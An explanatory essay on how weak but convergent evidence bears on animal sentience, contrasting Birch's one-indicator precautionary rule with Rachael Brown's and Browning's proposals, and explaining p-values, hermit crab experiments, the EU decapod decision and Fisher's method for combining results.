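# Weak but Convergent Evidence of Animal Sentience, and Whether Acting on It Is Unscientific

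## Sentience, indicators and statistical significance

Animal sentience is the capacity of animals to have experiences that feel good or bad, such as pain or pleasure. Almost no one doubts that dogs and monkeys are sentient. Researchers disagree about fish, crabs, insects and snails, and this matters in practice because lawmakers have to decide which animals a protection law should cover.

In a hypothetical case, five teams of researchers each look for a different sign of pain in a species of sea snail, and each team can test only ten animals. In every study, the snails' behaviour leans towards that of an animal in pain, but none of the five results is statistically significant. This means, roughly, that chance alone would produce such a result too often for the team to claim a finding. A regulator could treat these studies as five pieces of evidence or as none. In *Animal sentience and the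 precautionary principle*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch (2017) proposed a rule under which one credible sign, supported by a significant result, is enough for protection. The snail would not qualify. The philosopher Rachael Brown (2017) replied in *Not statistically significant, but still scientific* that several weak results pointing the same way can also be enough.

### Sentience and nociception

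In a broader sense, sentience covers every subjective experience, whether pleasant, unpleasant or neutral. An animal is sentient in this sense if there is something it is like to be that animal, which philosophers call phenomenal consciousness. Birch uses the narrower sense usual in animal welfare science, which covers only experiences with an attractive or aversive quality. Any animal that is sentient in the narrower sense is also sentient in the broader one, but the reverse may not be true. An animal might experience its own movements and the objects around it without any of it feeling good or bad, and the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has suggested that insects may be like this. Birch prefers the narrower sense because he thinks it is the one that matters when lawmakers decide whether to protect an animal.

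Pain is the usual test case, and it is easy to confuse with nociception, the nervous system's detection of harmful stimuli. Nociception can occur without felt pain. A person who touches a hot stove pulls the hand away before the burn begins to hurt, because the reflex runs through the spinal cord. Similarly, a snail that shrinks from a pinprick shows nociception, but this does not establish that it felt anything. The feeling need not be elaborate to count as pain. In Serious Science's *Animal Sentience*, Birch describes the pain that researchers look for in crabs as "just a kind of negative feeling" in response to injury or some other harmful stimulus.

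### Indicators

No instrument can directly measure what an animal feels, so researchers look for indicators. Birch defines an indicator as something observable that an experiment can detect and whose presence can credibly be explained by sentience. He leaves the list of indicators open for researchers in the field to maintain and revise together. Existing lists for pain include features of both the nervous system and behaviour, and Birch considers three behaviours particularly important.

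An animal makes a motivational trade-off when it behaves as if weighing its preference to avoid a harmful stimulus against its other preferences. The standard example comes from hermit crabs, which live in shells they find and prefer some kinds of shell to others. In 2009 experiments, Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel gave crabs electric shocks inside their shells and found that the crabs traded the quality of the shell against the intensity of the shock. A simple reflex would drive a crab out at the same intensity whatever shell it was in. According to Serious Science, Elwood reasons that a crab that combines information about the harm with information about what it needs and wants is doing so centrally, and that this could be evidence of pain.

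In conditioned place avoidance, an animal remembers where it encountered something harmful and later stays away from that place. Researchers test for this after the harm has ended, so a reflex response to the harm cannot explain the avoidance.

In the self-delivery of analgesics, an animal learns to give itself a pain-relieving drug such as an opioid, for instance by pressing a lever. If injured animals worked for the drug and healthy ones did not, pain relief would be a natural explanation. Rachael Brown counts this among the "gold standard" tests but points out that researchers must adapt its physiological, cognitive and behavioural demands to each species, which is not always possible. A snail that cannot press the lever, or whose body does not respond to the drug, will fail the test whether or not it is in pain.

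Birch defends these indicators partly by appeal to theory. Theories of consciousness differ greatly, but many tie subjective experience to the way a brain integrates information from several sources and makes it available for decisions, memory and learning. All three behaviours seem to need that sort of integration. He also makes a simpler argument, an inference to the best explanation. He argues that pain explains these behaviours better than rival hypotheses do, and that this is a reason, though not a conclusive one, to believe the animals feel pain.

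### What a p-value measures

To claim that the snail shows conditioned place avoidance, a team has to rule out luck, usually with a p-value. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) gives the American Statistical Association's position on what p-values mean. A p-value is the chance of getting data at least as extreme as the actual data if a specified statistical model were true. The model usually includes a null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no effect.

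Suppose the team shocks ten snails in one of two chambers and later lets each snail choose between them. Seven choose the safe chamber. If the shocks had no lasting effect and the snails had no prior preference for either chamber, each choice would be like a coin toss. Ten tosses have 1,024 equally likely outcomes, and 176 of these correspond to at least seven snails choosing the safe chamber. The p-value is therefore 176/1,024, or about 0.17. (A test that also counts equally lopsided results in the opposite direction doubles this figure.) By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05, so seven out of ten is not significant. Eight out of ten gives 0.055, which is still slightly too high, so at least nine snails would have to choose the safe chamber.

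The 0.05 threshold is a convention. Wasserstein and Lazar recall that the statistician George Cobb described its use as circular: colleges teach it because scientists and journal editors use it, and they use it because colleges taught it to them. A p-value is calculated on the assumption that there is no effect, so it cannot give the probability that this assumption is true. A p-value of 0.17 therefore does not mean that there is a 17 per cent chance that luck produced the result, or an 83 per cent chance that the snails really avoid the chamber.

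A non-significant result does not prove that there is no effect, though it is often read that way. Suppose that 70 per cent of all snails of this species would avoid the chamber. A team that tests ten of them needs at least nine to avoid it for a significant result, and that will happen only about 15 per cent of the time. If all five teams ran independent tests of this size on real effects of this strength, there would be about a 45 per cent chance of getting the snail's record of five non-significant results.

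Medical statisticians have complained about this error for decades. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, judged it a far greater problem than over-reading significant results. In a letter, *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence*, Altman and Bland (2004) discussed a trial of adenoidectomy, the surgical removal of the adenoids, to prevent further middle-ear infections. The trial's investigators had concluded that the operation is not effective. Yet their 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, included an absolute risk reduction of 18 per cent, or 18 fewer patients in every hundred with further infections. The data may have counted against the 25 per cent reduction the investigators had been looking for, but "not effective" was too strong a conclusion. Seth and Dienes (2017), in *The value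 of Bayesian statistics for assessing credible evidence of animal sentience*, make the general point for animal research that a standard significance test can fail to provide evidence against the null hypothesis but cannot provide evidence for it.

People also make the opposite mistake of taking a significant result as proof of a large or important effect. Significance depends on how many animals the team tested as well as on what the animals did. If a team tested 10,000 snails and 5,100 of them avoided the chamber, the p-value would be about 0.02, although the snails would have avoided it only slightly more often than chance. The same proportion can also give very different p-values. If seven snails out of ten avoid the chamber, the p-value is 0.17, but if 28 out of 40 do, it is about 0.008. Wasserstein and Lazar add that a p-value near 0.05 is by itself only weak evidence against the null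 hypothesis, and Wasserstein (2019) warns against believing that an effect exists merely because it reached significance. So a single study with a p-value just under the threshold differs less from the snail's five near misses than the labels "significant" and "not significant" suggest.

### Detection and attribution

Even a perfect experiment on place avoidance would establish only that the snail avoids certain places. Concluding that it feels pain requires two inferences. The first, detection, is from the data to the claim that the animal shows the indicator. The second, attribution, is from the indicator to the claim that the animal is sentient. Seth and Dienes use place avoidance to illustrate this distinction, asking separately how strongly the data support the claim that a species shows the behaviour and how strongly the behaviour, once established, supports the claim that the species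 is sentient. A p-value bears only on detection and, however small, is not the probability that an animal can suffer.

Evidence is weak when it shifts the probability of sentience only a little, and the weakness can be in detection or attribution. The five snail studies are weak at detection because ten animals are too few to separate a real tendency from luck. Suppose instead that a team pricks a thousand snails with a pin and nearly all of them shrink back. This establishes the response beyond reasonable doubt, but it barely changes the probability of sentience, because animals with no feelings could have the same reflex. The more often non-sentient animals show an indicator, the less it supports attributing sentience, whatever the sample size. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of this support.

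Rachael Brown lists reasons why evidence of sentience is so often weak. She does not sort them by step, but most of them concern detection. Samples are small because captive populations are small and wild animals may be hard to study, given their temperament or way of life. Much of the evidence is anecdote or casual observation, which lacks the controls of a laboratory study. Tests designed for one species may fit another badly. Her other two reasons involve attribution. Heavily trained or habituated animals may behave in ways that others of their species do not, which makes detection harder, and their training may explain the behaviour without any appeal to feeling, which makes attribution harder. Evolutionary distance is mainly a problem for attribution. A brain structure that a monkey and a human inherited from a common ancestor probably has a similar function in both, but this argument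 weakens as the animal becomes more distant from humans and from other species that scientists widely accept as sentient.

Researchers disagree about how weak attribution is in general. In *Unconscious humans, autonomous machines and the difficulty of knowing which animals are sentient*, Dawkins (2022) argues that many complex behaviours occur without sentience, even in humans. She adds that simple machines could easily meet all eight criteria in a framework that other researchers had proposed for judging sentience in crabs and their relatives. If she is right, an animal could pass every test and still feel nothing. Her machines do show that meeting the criteria doesn't prove sentience. But they are weaker evidence of how often non-sentient animals would meet the criteria, since an engineer can build a device to pass a particular test and animals did not evolve to pass it. Nobody can check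 that frequency directly. Researchers can calculate how often chance would produce seven avoiders out of ten, but they have no agreed set of non-sentient animals in which to count trade-offs or place avoidance, so the strength of the attribution step rests on theory and judgement.

### The precautionary principle

Lawmakers cannot wait for this uncertainty to be resolved, so many writers on animal welfare appeal to the precautionary principle. Its standard wording is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), under which states facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" may not treat "lack of full scientific certainty" as "a reason for postponing cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". Birch adapts the principle to animals by replacing environmental damage with "serious, negative animal welfare outcomes" and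 applying it to uncertainty about sentience. He points to the number of animals affected to answer the possible objection that one animal's pain is too small a matter for a principle made for environmental disasters. Wild fisheries catch between one and three trillion fish a year, and laboratories in the European Union were using about 11.5 million vertebrates a year on the figures he had.

The wording removes an excuse for delay, but it leaves open how much evidence, short of certainty, is enough. Critics have called it vague, partly for that reason. Birch draws on the philosopher Stephen John, who treats precautionary principles as a combination of two rules. Under the rule about evidence, when there is a live scientific hypothesis that some human action causes a seriously bad outcome, policymakers should deliberately set a low bar for accepting it for purposes of policy. Birch's example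 is the suspicion that neonicotinoids, a class of insecticides, cause bee colonies to collapse. Regulators should require some evidence before they act, but not so much that years of preventable harm occur first.

Birch's rule about action applies once the evidence clears the bar. Policymakers should then act promptly to prevent the outcome by the cheapest effective means, without asking whether preventing it is worthwhile given their other goals. Birch concedes that both rules are controversial. Anyone who thinks a factual claim should never face a deliberately low burden of proof will reject the rule about evidence, and anyone who wants expected costs weighed against expected benefits before every action will reject the rule about action.

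For the snail, the dispute is over the rule about evidence and which step should have the low bar. A regulator could lower the bar at detection, for example by accepting p-values of up to 0.2, and a result of seven snails out of ten would then count. Birch rejects this. He wants normal scientific standards for the experiments and the data analysis, and lowers the bar only afterwards, by letting a single indicator in one species be enough to attribute sentience to its whole order. The cases Rachael Brown has in mind are weak at detection, where Birch makes no allowance.

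## The 2017 dispute over one strong indicator or several weak ones

Birch published his proposal in the journal *Animal Sentience* with an open call for commentary. Most commentators agreed that the precautionary principle can apply to animals whose sentience is uncertain, but disagreed with him about how much evidence to require. Some wanted him to require more than one indicator. Others, including Rachael Brown, wanted him to accept evidence that his rule excluded. Birch (2017) responded to both groups in *Refining the precautionary framework* and amended his rules, but he rejected Brown's proposed change.

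### Birch's two rules

Birch calls his rule about evidence BAR, because it sets an evidential bar, though "one-indicator rule" describes it better. It applies only to drafting animal protection law. For that purpose, there is enough evidence that all the animals of an order are sentient once researchers have statistically significant evidence of "at least one credible indicator of sentience" in at least one of its species. An order is a fairly broad group. The roughly 300 species of octopus, for example, make up a single order. The evidence must come from experiments that "meet normal scientific standards". Under the companion rule about action, ACT, lawmakers should aim to bring every animal that clears this bar within the scope of animal protection law.

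Evidence that an animal has an indicator of sentience must meet normal scientific standards, so anecdotes do not count. Evidence that does not come with a p-value, such as anatomical findings, must meet the usual standards for its kind. Birch insists on normal standards because critics of the precautionary principle sometimes accuse its defenders of lowering them.

Birch requires only one indicator because even one is hard to establish in an animal like a crab, and requiring more would bring back the delays that the precautionary principle is meant to prevent. He also allows the result for one species to be extended to its whole order. Decapods, the order that includes crabs and lobsters, have around 15,000 species, and researchers have looked for sentience in only a handful of them. Birch accepts that some species in an order might be sentient and others not, but thinks that testing each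 one separately would leave lawmakers unable to act. He stops at the order because the next rank up, the class, is too mixed. The class that contains crabs also contains krill, and he calls going from crabs to krill a "strikingly large jump".

These are practical reasons for choosing the order, and they are not evidence that sentience follows the boundaries between orders. Two commentators objected that modern taxonomists regard such ranks as artificial. Birch agreed, but kept the order because it is a broad, familiar and fairly unambiguous unit for lawmakers.

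ACT gives lawmakers a reason to add orders of animals to the law but no reason to remove any, so an unstudied order of fish keeps whatever protection it has. It doesn't specify what the protection should be, because an octopus and a sheep need different things. Under ACT, lawmakers would consider costs only when deciding what protection to give.

Birch rejected the still lower bar of presuming that every animal is sentient until someone proves otherwise. He did so because it would make research on sentience almost irrelevant to the law and would extend regulation to the nematode worms and fruit flies on which much biomedical research depends. One commentator, Leadbeater, defended the presumption and suggested requiring strong evidence to show that an animal is not sentient. Birch replied that nobody has clear standards for such evidence. If the absence of credible indicators were enough to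 rebut the presumption, the result would be much the same as under his own rule.

### The hermit crab experiments

Birch uses Elwood and Appel's work on hermit crabs as his model of evidence that meets the evidential bar. *Changing priorities about protective shelters* (Elwood, 2025) reviews this work alongside later experiments. Except in extreme circumstances, a hermit crab leaves its shell only when it has another to move into. Elwood and Appel housed some crabs in periwinkle shells, which hermit crabs prefer, and others in top snail shells, which are less popular. They had adapted the shells to deliver shocks to the crab's abdomen.

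In one of the 2009 experiments, the shocks began at a low voltage and rose every two seconds. Most crabs eventually left their shells, which is dangerous for a hermit crab. Those in the preferred shells stayed until the shocks reached 17.7 volts on average, compared with 14.99 volts for those in the less preferred shells.

*A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes*, a review of research on crustaceans, reports that the crabs first withdrew or "shrugged" at about the same voltage in both kinds of shell. This makes it unlikely that periwinkle shells just insulate crabs better, since better insulation should have raised that voltage too. The shell affected only when the crabs left, the part of their behaviour that looks like a decision.

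The other experiment used weaker shocks of constant strength. Elwood and Appel (2009), in *Pain experience in hermit crabs?*, report that only shocked crabs left their shells and that fewer left the preferred kind of shell. Some of those that left attacked the shell as they would in a fight with another crab. Most crabs stayed in their shells despite ten 8-volt shocks at 20-second intervals. The experimenters then offered them a new shell, which they were more likely to approach and enter than unshocked crabs were. They also reached it sooner and probed it less before moving in. The shocks had stopped by then, so a reflex could not explain the difference. Elwood's review also reports similar changes in a further experiment, in which the crabs had to wait 24 hours for the new shell.

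A later experiment, *Trade-offs between predator avoidance and electric shock avoidance in hermit crabs* (2016), varied the danger outside the shell instead of the quality of the shell. According to Elwood, as the voltage rose, 95 per cent of crabs left their shells in water with no added odour, 80 per cent left when they could smell a harmless animal, and only 41 per cent left when they could smell a predator. The voltage at which crabs left did not differ between the groups.

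The 2009 studies are Birch's best example of strong evidence, and he praises their large sample, careful protocol and precise statistics. Under his rule, they are enough to attribute sentience to every decapod as a precaution, and ACT then brings all 15,000 species within the scope of the law. But he also says that Elwood's results, which meet the conventional threshold for p-values, would miss the much stricter threshold of 0.005 that a group of psychologists has proposed. If that became the normal standard, he would want the experiments repeated with larger samples.

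The attribution step is less secure. Elwood writes that the trade-offs are consistent with pain but do not prove it. Simon Brown and Birch (2025) explain why in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?*. An animal probably cannot feel pain from an injury unless its brain processes the information centrally, and trade-offs are evidence of such processing. But the brain also integrates a great deal of information unconsciously, for example to control posture. Evidence of central processing may therefore raise the probability of pain and still leave it low, so the 2017 dispute was not simply a choice between strong and weak evidence.

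### The European decision on decapods

Birch had a particular policy failure in mind. In 2003, as the European Commission prepared to replace its 1986 law on animals used in research, an expert working group advised it to protect some invertebrates. The group wanted each addition to be based on sound scientific evidence of sentience, but it also wanted the Commission to apply the precautionary principle. In 2005, the animal health and welfare panel of the EU's food safety agency recommended protecting decapods. It relied mainly on experiments by Hector Maldonado and colleagues, who had found that morphine weakened crabs' defensive responses. A 2008 draft law adopted the recommendation.

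British biomedical researchers objected fiercely. In 2009, representatives of the UK's bioscience sector argued that regulation would add bureaucracy without improving the animals' welfare and make European science less competitive. Leszek Borysiewicz, then head of the Medical Research Council, told a House of Lords committee that restrictions would make it harder to use such animals in place of others, including primates. Birch took this last objection most seriously. He proposed lighter reporting duties for research on decapods than on fish, which would preserve the incentive to substitute while still protecting decapods. After negotiations between the Commission and the member states, the final law of 2010 extended protection to cephalopods, lampreys and hagfish, but not to decapods.

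The two sides had also disagreed about the evidence. The panel placed decapods in its top category, for animals in which the evidence "clearly indicates" a capacity for pain and distress. The bioscience representatives replied that "extensive studies" had found no scientific evidence that decapods perceive pain. Birch thinks the panel, which wrote before the hermit crab experiments, overstated what was then a modest case. He thinks the bioscience representatives were also wrong, because no one had studied the question extensively and the latest experiments available to them did provide evidence of sentience.

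A 2011 study undermined the panel's main evidence. Stuart Barr and Robert Elwood found no sign that morphine relieved pain in shore crabs, and suggested that the drug had temporarily left the crabs in the earlier experiments unable to move. Birch still thought the case for decapods was strong, as researchers had since found other indicators. His response is reasonable, but it shows the risk of relying on one indicator, because the case would have failed without the others.

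### Critics who found the bar too low

That risk worried several commentators. Culum Brown (2017), in *A risk assessment and phylogenetic approach*, proposed spreading the burden of proof across broad groups of related animals and giving more weight to cases where more animals are at stake. According to Birch, Brown also wanted at least two credible indicators, so that there would be two independent lines of evidence. Mallatt (2017), in *Shoring up the precautionary BAR*, also asked for one more indicator.

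In *Scientific uncertainty and the animal sentience precautionary principle* (2017), the neuroscientist Michael Woodruff wanted the number of indicators "substantially increased". His political concern is that if the evidence behind a law is thin, opponents can exploit the uncertainty and legislators can ignore the evidence. He points to the campaign against leaded petrol in the United States, which took about six decades. His scientific concern is that Birch's rule relies on generalising from one experiment to others like it and from one species to an order. He argues that studies of crabs have already produced results contrary to both generalisations. Even a result that holds up may have an explanation other than sentience, such as simple associative learning. Woodruff would therefore like a battery of tests from several disciplines, modelled on those toxicologists use to look for slight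 effects of chemicals on the nervous system.

Another critic, Adamo, objected that artificial intelligence can already do some of the learning that researchers take as a sign of sentience. Her example was a 2012 neural network that controlled a small robotic rat and learned to find a platform in a water maze. Birch replied that he was not certain such systems lack sentience, so their success does not prove that the learning is possible without it. But his uncertainty gives no reason to treat the learning as a sign of sentience.

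Birch answered those who wanted two indicators that requiring one is less lenient than it sounds, because only demanding indicators should be on the list. For instance, there must be evidence that the animal combines information about an injury with other information, and having nerve cells that detect injury is not enough. He noted that decapods could meet a requirement of two anyway, with trade-offs and conditioned place avoidance, but that it would be harder for less-studied animals to meet. If lawmakers leave such an animal out of a new law because it has only one indicator, they may not return to the question for decades.

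Birch amended both rules and called the result version 1.1. The change to the one-indicator rule came from Culum Brown and made it easier to satisfy. A third order now qualifies if two others have each met the original standard and normal methods of reconstructing evolutionary history make it likely that the third is sentient too. Suppose researchers have good evidence of sentience in the orders that include carp and salmon. If sentience is unlikely to have evolved separately in each, their common ancestor was probably sentient. Lawmakers could then protect all of that ancestor's descendants, including orders of fish that no one has tested. Birch again excludes hunches and anecdotes.

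ACT gained two further clauses. The first applies protection across all human activity, including farming, research, conservation and recreation. The second is a concession to the critics who wanted more indicators. Where experts dispute whether an order meets the bar, or where it has one indicator but not two, the government may fund urgent research and review the case after a short time instead of protecting the order at once. If no significant evidence has appeared on either side by then, the presumption is in favour of protection.

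The concession is small, because an order with one undisputed indicator still satisfies Birch's rule about evidence. The critics have won a delay but not a higher standard. If the research finds nothing new, a single indicator again leads to protection. The new clause is also in tension with ACT's main instruction to protect every order that meets the bar. Nor does the clause help the sea snail, which has no established indicator after five non-significant results, and nobody could seriously dispute that it falls short.

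### Rachael Brown's three patterns

Rachael Brown thinks the precautionary principle should cover animals like the snail. She points to practical obstacles in research on animal sentience, such as small samples, unusual subjects, reliance on anecdote, evolutionary distance and tests that do not suit the species. Most of these would weaken the evidence whether or not the animal was sentient, so a species can fail Birch's rule because it is rare or hard to test.

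She accepts that the evidence may also be poor because the species is not sentient. To judge between these possibilities, she compares the weak results with one another and distinguishes three patterns. In the first, many lines of weak evidence all point towards sentience. In the second, a little weak evidence points towards sentience and many lines point against it. In the third, many weak lines show no overall trend.

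The snail fits the first pattern, since all five studies leaned towards pain. Suppose instead that only one had leaned that way and four had clearly leaned the other way, or that the five had shown no consistent direction. The regulator would have no significant result in favour of sentience in any of these three cases, so the snail would fail under Birch's rule each time. Yet few people would say the regulator had learned the same thing about the snail in all three.

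Rachael Brown then makes an inference to the best explanation. If the snail feels pain, different tests for pain should tend to lean the same way, even if ten animals are too few for any one test to reach significance. Sentience would therefore explain why the results agree in the first pattern, whereas the second and third patterns show little or no agreement to explain. Brown claims only that the first pattern provides "some empirical justification" for precaution, and she would keep Birch's original route to protection alongside the new one. She thinks this suits the original purpose of the precautionary principle.

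Rachael Brown also points out that Birch himself relies on inference to the best explanation, which is part of her answer to the worry that her proposal is unscientific. But his inference is less like hers than she suggests. Birch starts with behaviour that an experiment has already established, such as a crab's trade-off between shocks and shells, and uses the inference at the attribution step, arguing that pain best explains the behaviour. Brown starts with five tendencies, any of which might be due to luck, and moves from their agreement straight to sentience. She therefore has to rule out both the possibility that the snails feel nothing and the possibility that they do not show the behaviours at all. The agreement could come from chance, from some cause other than pain that affects all five tests, or from contrary results going unpublished. She does not discuss these alternatives, so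 her argument shows that sentience is a natural explanation of the first pattern, but not yet that it is the best one.

Her disagreement with Culum Brown and Mallatt is narrower than it seems. They also want several independent lines of evidence, because these are harder to explain away than one. But they want each line to meet normal standards on its own, whereas she thinks agreement between lines can partly make up for weakness in the individual lines.

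### Browning's case for anecdotes

In *Anecdotes can be evidence too* (2017), Heather Browning, then a zookeeper and a doctoral student in philosophy, defends anecdotal evidence, which rarely comes with a p-value. She argues that Birch's rule is so strict that it may leave the precautionary principle with little use. If an animal has already shown a credible indicator in a well-run experiment, scientists may be able to infer sentience in the ordinary way. Precaution matters most when there is some evidence, but less than that.

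She would accept anecdotes only if they come repeatedly and independently from researchers or keepers who know the species very well, and only if there is a plausible link between what they saw and the conclusion. Some facts about animals were first reported this way. Scientists were reluctant to accept that orangutans imitate, because the reports were anecdotal and laboratories could not reproduce the behaviour, until 1993, when two researchers analysed a large collection of single observations. Hunters and explorers described infanticide among animals for a century before systematic observation confirmed it.

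Her main example is the cephalopods, which include octopuses, squid and cuttlefish. People who knew octopuses had long told stories of their cleverness, but octopuses did poorly in experiments, and researchers tended to dismiss the stories. Godfrey-Smith has suggested that the experiments were partly to blame, because octopuses do not settle quietly into a laboratory and often use the apparatus for their own purposes. Later research supported the anecdotes. Britain had regulated animal experiments since 1876 but did not protect the common octopus until 1993, and European rules covering all cephalopods took effect only in 2013. Between 2005 and 2011, researchers in the EU published at least 370 papers on cephalopods using methods that could cause pain or suffering. According to a survey that Browning cites, they carried out no such studies between 2013 and 2015. She believes that taking the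 anecdotes seriously could have prevented much of the earlier suffering.

The example shows that waiting for experiments can do serious harm. It is weaker evidence that anecdotes are reliable, because Browning chose a case in which they turned out to be right. To know how far to trust such reports, a regulator would also need to know how often experienced observers have been wrong. The octopus stories were also largely about intelligence, and an animal could be intelligent without feeling pain. Browning makes mistakes less serious by matching the response to the strength of the evidence, so a body of good anecdotes might justify more careful handling without expensive regulation.

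### Birch's refusal

Birch found Browning's case persuasive but rejected it, and he rejected Rachael Brown's proposal for similar reasons. He agreed that for many species the only evidence is limited and poor. He also said that he did not distrust anecdotes in general, and that a collection of reports from reliable sources can be useful evidence when people just want to understand how animals behave. But he worried about what happens to such evidence when people are fighting over a law.

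Experts who advise lawmakers have different priorities. Animal welfare scientists think first of the animals, bioscience representatives of the research that might not happen, and the food industry of prices and jobs. This gives each side reason to doubt the others. Birch sees this in the European argument over decapods. In his account, the panel overstated the evidence, which let its opponents attack its reliability, and the opponents then made misleading claims of their own. He concludes that both sides need an "objective and transparent" standard that they can accept in advance despite their different interests. Anecdotes cannot provide one, because opponents can always say that observers saw what they wanted to see.

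Weak evidence of other kinds presents a similar difficulty. If the rule admitted it, someone would have to decide how much was enough, and Birch thinks the rule would give no clear answer. He illustrates this with *Stentor*, a single-celled organism that lives attached to a surface and filters food from the water. Early in the twentieth century, the biologist H. S. Jennings directed a stream of coloured particles at these cells. They bent away, then tried other responses, and eventually broke loose and swam off if the stream continued. In 1961, another specialist, Tartar, reported that recently fed cells seemed more likely to keep feeding despite a disturbance, while unfed cells seemed more likely to leave at once. This resembles a motivational trade-off, though Birch regards it as a hypothesis to be tested by experiment. It is still evidence of a sort, and he asks how much stronger the evidence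 must be before lawmakers respond. His own rule sets a definite threshold of one statistically significant result for one indicator on a published list.

*Stentor* is a difficult case for Browning too. Jennings and Tartar knew the organism well and their reports were not casual, so they nearly meet her standard for anecdotes. She could ask for more observers or a more plausible link to sentience, but she would then have to explain how many observers, or how plausible a link, would be enough.

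Another commentator, the sociologist Leslie Irvine, asked whether statistical significance is objective enough for the role Birch gives it. Birch acknowledged that researchers can try different analyses until one gives a p-value below 0.05, and that journals may prefer to publish positive results. He replied that the rule should follow normal scientific standards as they change, even if that means discounting studies that now qualify. He admitted that this may sound conservative, but thought that only such a standard could stop powerful opponents from blocking new protections.

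He also conceded that the right standard of evidence depends on what it is used for, and that his rule is only for deciding which animals the law should cover. An animal welfare organisation choosing where to spend its money, or a funding body deciding which species researchers should study next, might reasonably use a different standard that admits some anecdotal evidence.

### Sound inferences and usable laws

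This concession implies that poor evidence carries some information about which animals may be sentient, since otherwise it could not properly guide a funding body towards one species rather than another. Birch's remaining objection is about law. He argues that a rule admitting such evidence would be too vague to survive a political fight, which does not show that Rachael Brown's inference is unsound.

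Rachael Brown has the stronger argument about the inference itself. A result that falls short of significance can still shift the probability of sentience, and a regulator can learn more from the direction of several such results than from the fact that each fell short. By 2025, Birch was taking a similar view of research. He and Simon Brown recommend running many different tests and looking for patterns in the results, since "no single test will be conclusive". But their advice is about how scientists should investigate sentience, and they do not propose that a set of non-significant results should trigger protection.

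Rachael Brown does not say how many lines of evidence are needed, how to measure how weak they may be, or how many negative results would turn her first pattern into her third. If four of the snail studies leaned towards pain and one against, a welfare scientist might see convergence and a bioscience representative might see a mixed record. Her argument gives them no way to settle this disagreement, which is the kind Birch fears.

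But lawmakers could supply the missing rule by deciding beforehand how to combine weak results and how strong the total must be. They could then apply that standard as openly as a threshold for p-values. Seth and Dienes suggest the Bayes factor, a kind of likelihood ratio, as one tool for setting the standard. Birch shows that a vague clause about weak evidence would be hard to use, but he does not show that the clause has to be vague.

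His rule also leaves more to judgement than he implies, because someone has to draw up the list of indicators. If experiments confirmed several indicators in *Stentor*, he writes, people would have to either take those indicators off the list or give a single-celled organism some legal protection. He does not know which he would prefer. The p-value would not help them choose, and the same competing interests would affect the decision.

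The European case also does not support Birch's rule as directly as he suggests. In his original article, he treats the morphine experiments as high-quality evidence of one credible indicator, so the panel already had the kind of evidence his rule requires. The panel's opponents denied that there was any such evidence, and decapods lost their place in the law. An agreed standard might have prevented this, but there was none, so the episode cannot show that one would have worked. The episode gives lawmakers a reason to agree on some standard in advance, but it does not favour one indicator over several weaker ones.

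For the snail, Birch's concession may be good enough. Five studies that lean the same way are a good reason to fund a larger one. If 70 per cent of the species would avoid a chamber where they had received shocks, a test of 40 snails would give a significant result about 81 per cent of the time, compared with about 15 per cent for a test of ten. One such result would bring the snail's whole order under the law. But researchers would need to find 40 snails, and for many of the species Rachael Brown has in mind, they may be unable to collect a sample large enough for a significant result, however much funding they have. Under Birch's rule, such a species is protected only if there is evidence from a relative that is easier to test, and if no relative qualifies, it may remain unprotected indefinitely.

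## How weak results add up

The simplest alternative to Rachael Brown's explanation of the snail's five results is chance. No single study had enough animals to rule it out. But five chance results in the same direction are less likely than one, and statisticians can calculate by how much.

A regulator who only counts significant results will find none among the five and may conclude that there is nothing to explain. McKenzie and Brennan (2024) call this method unacceptable in *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, a chapter of the handbook that the medical research organisation Cochrane publishes for reviewers. The method counts non-significant results as failures, and McKenzie and Brennan cite a proof that its chance of detecting a real effect tends towards zero as studies accumulate, unless the studies are large and the effect is at least moderate. If each study has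 only a 15 per cent chance of reaching significance, adding studies makes it more certain that most of them will fall short.

### Fisher's method

The statistician Ronald Fisher published a better method in 1925. It starts from the product of the p-values, because the chance that several independent events all happen is the product of their separate chances. But the product is not itself a p-value. Five results with p = 0.5, which is about what one would expect when nothing is going on, have a product of 0.03, simply because multiplying fractions gives a smaller fraction. Fisher's method corrects for this. For k studies, it uses the statistic

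X² = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₖ)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Small p-values make X² large. If there is no effect in any of the studies, each p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and −2 ln p then follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom (the number that fixes the distribution's shape). The sum for k independent studies follows a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. The combined p-value is the chance that this distribution produces a value at least as large as X².

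If all five snail studies had p = 0.10, X² would be 23.0 on 10 degrees of freedom, and the combined p-value would be about 0.011. Chance alone would produce agreement at least this strong about once in 94 attempts, even though no single study reached significance. If all five had p = 0.20, the combined p-value would be about 0.097, and the regulator could not rule out chance by the usual 0.05 standard. Five equal results meet that standard when each has a p-value of about 0.16 or lower.

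The p-values must come from one-sided tests for an effect in the same direction. Each study may contribute only one outcome, chosen before the results are seen. A study that reports only "not significant" cannot be included, because its p-value could be anything from 0.05 to 1. The calculation also assumes that the studies are independent and that the regulator has seen all of them.

The choice of method can matter as much as the data. Suppose five studies each test ten snails for a sign of pain that chance would produce half the time, and in every study seven of the ten show it. Each p-value is 0.17, and Fisher's method combines the five into 0.062, just short of significance. Another method is to pool the snails. If only chance were at work, the 50 results would be like 50 coin tosses, and the probability of 35 or more heads is only 0.003. A third method counts how many studies found the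 sign in more than half their snails. Leaving ties aside, the probability that all five would do so by chance is 1 in 32, or 0.031.

All three calculations are legitimate tests of the hypothesis that luck explains all the results. Fisher's method is overcautious here because it assumes a p-value can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, but a test of ten snails can produce only eleven p-values. A regulator who picked a method after seeing the data could get either answer, which shows why McKenzie and Brennan want reviewers to choose their method in advance and check whether another would have changed the result.

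Pooling can make up for small samples. If each of the five signs really occurred in 70 per cent of snails, the test on all 50 results would reach significance about 86 per cent of the time. A single study of 40 snails would reach it slightly less often, and with pooling no team would need more than ten snails.

### At least one real effect

A significant combined p-value is evidence that there is an effect in at least one study, but it does not identify which. One strong result among five can produce it even if the other four are pure noise. McKenzie and Brennan add that the combined value does not show how large any effect is.

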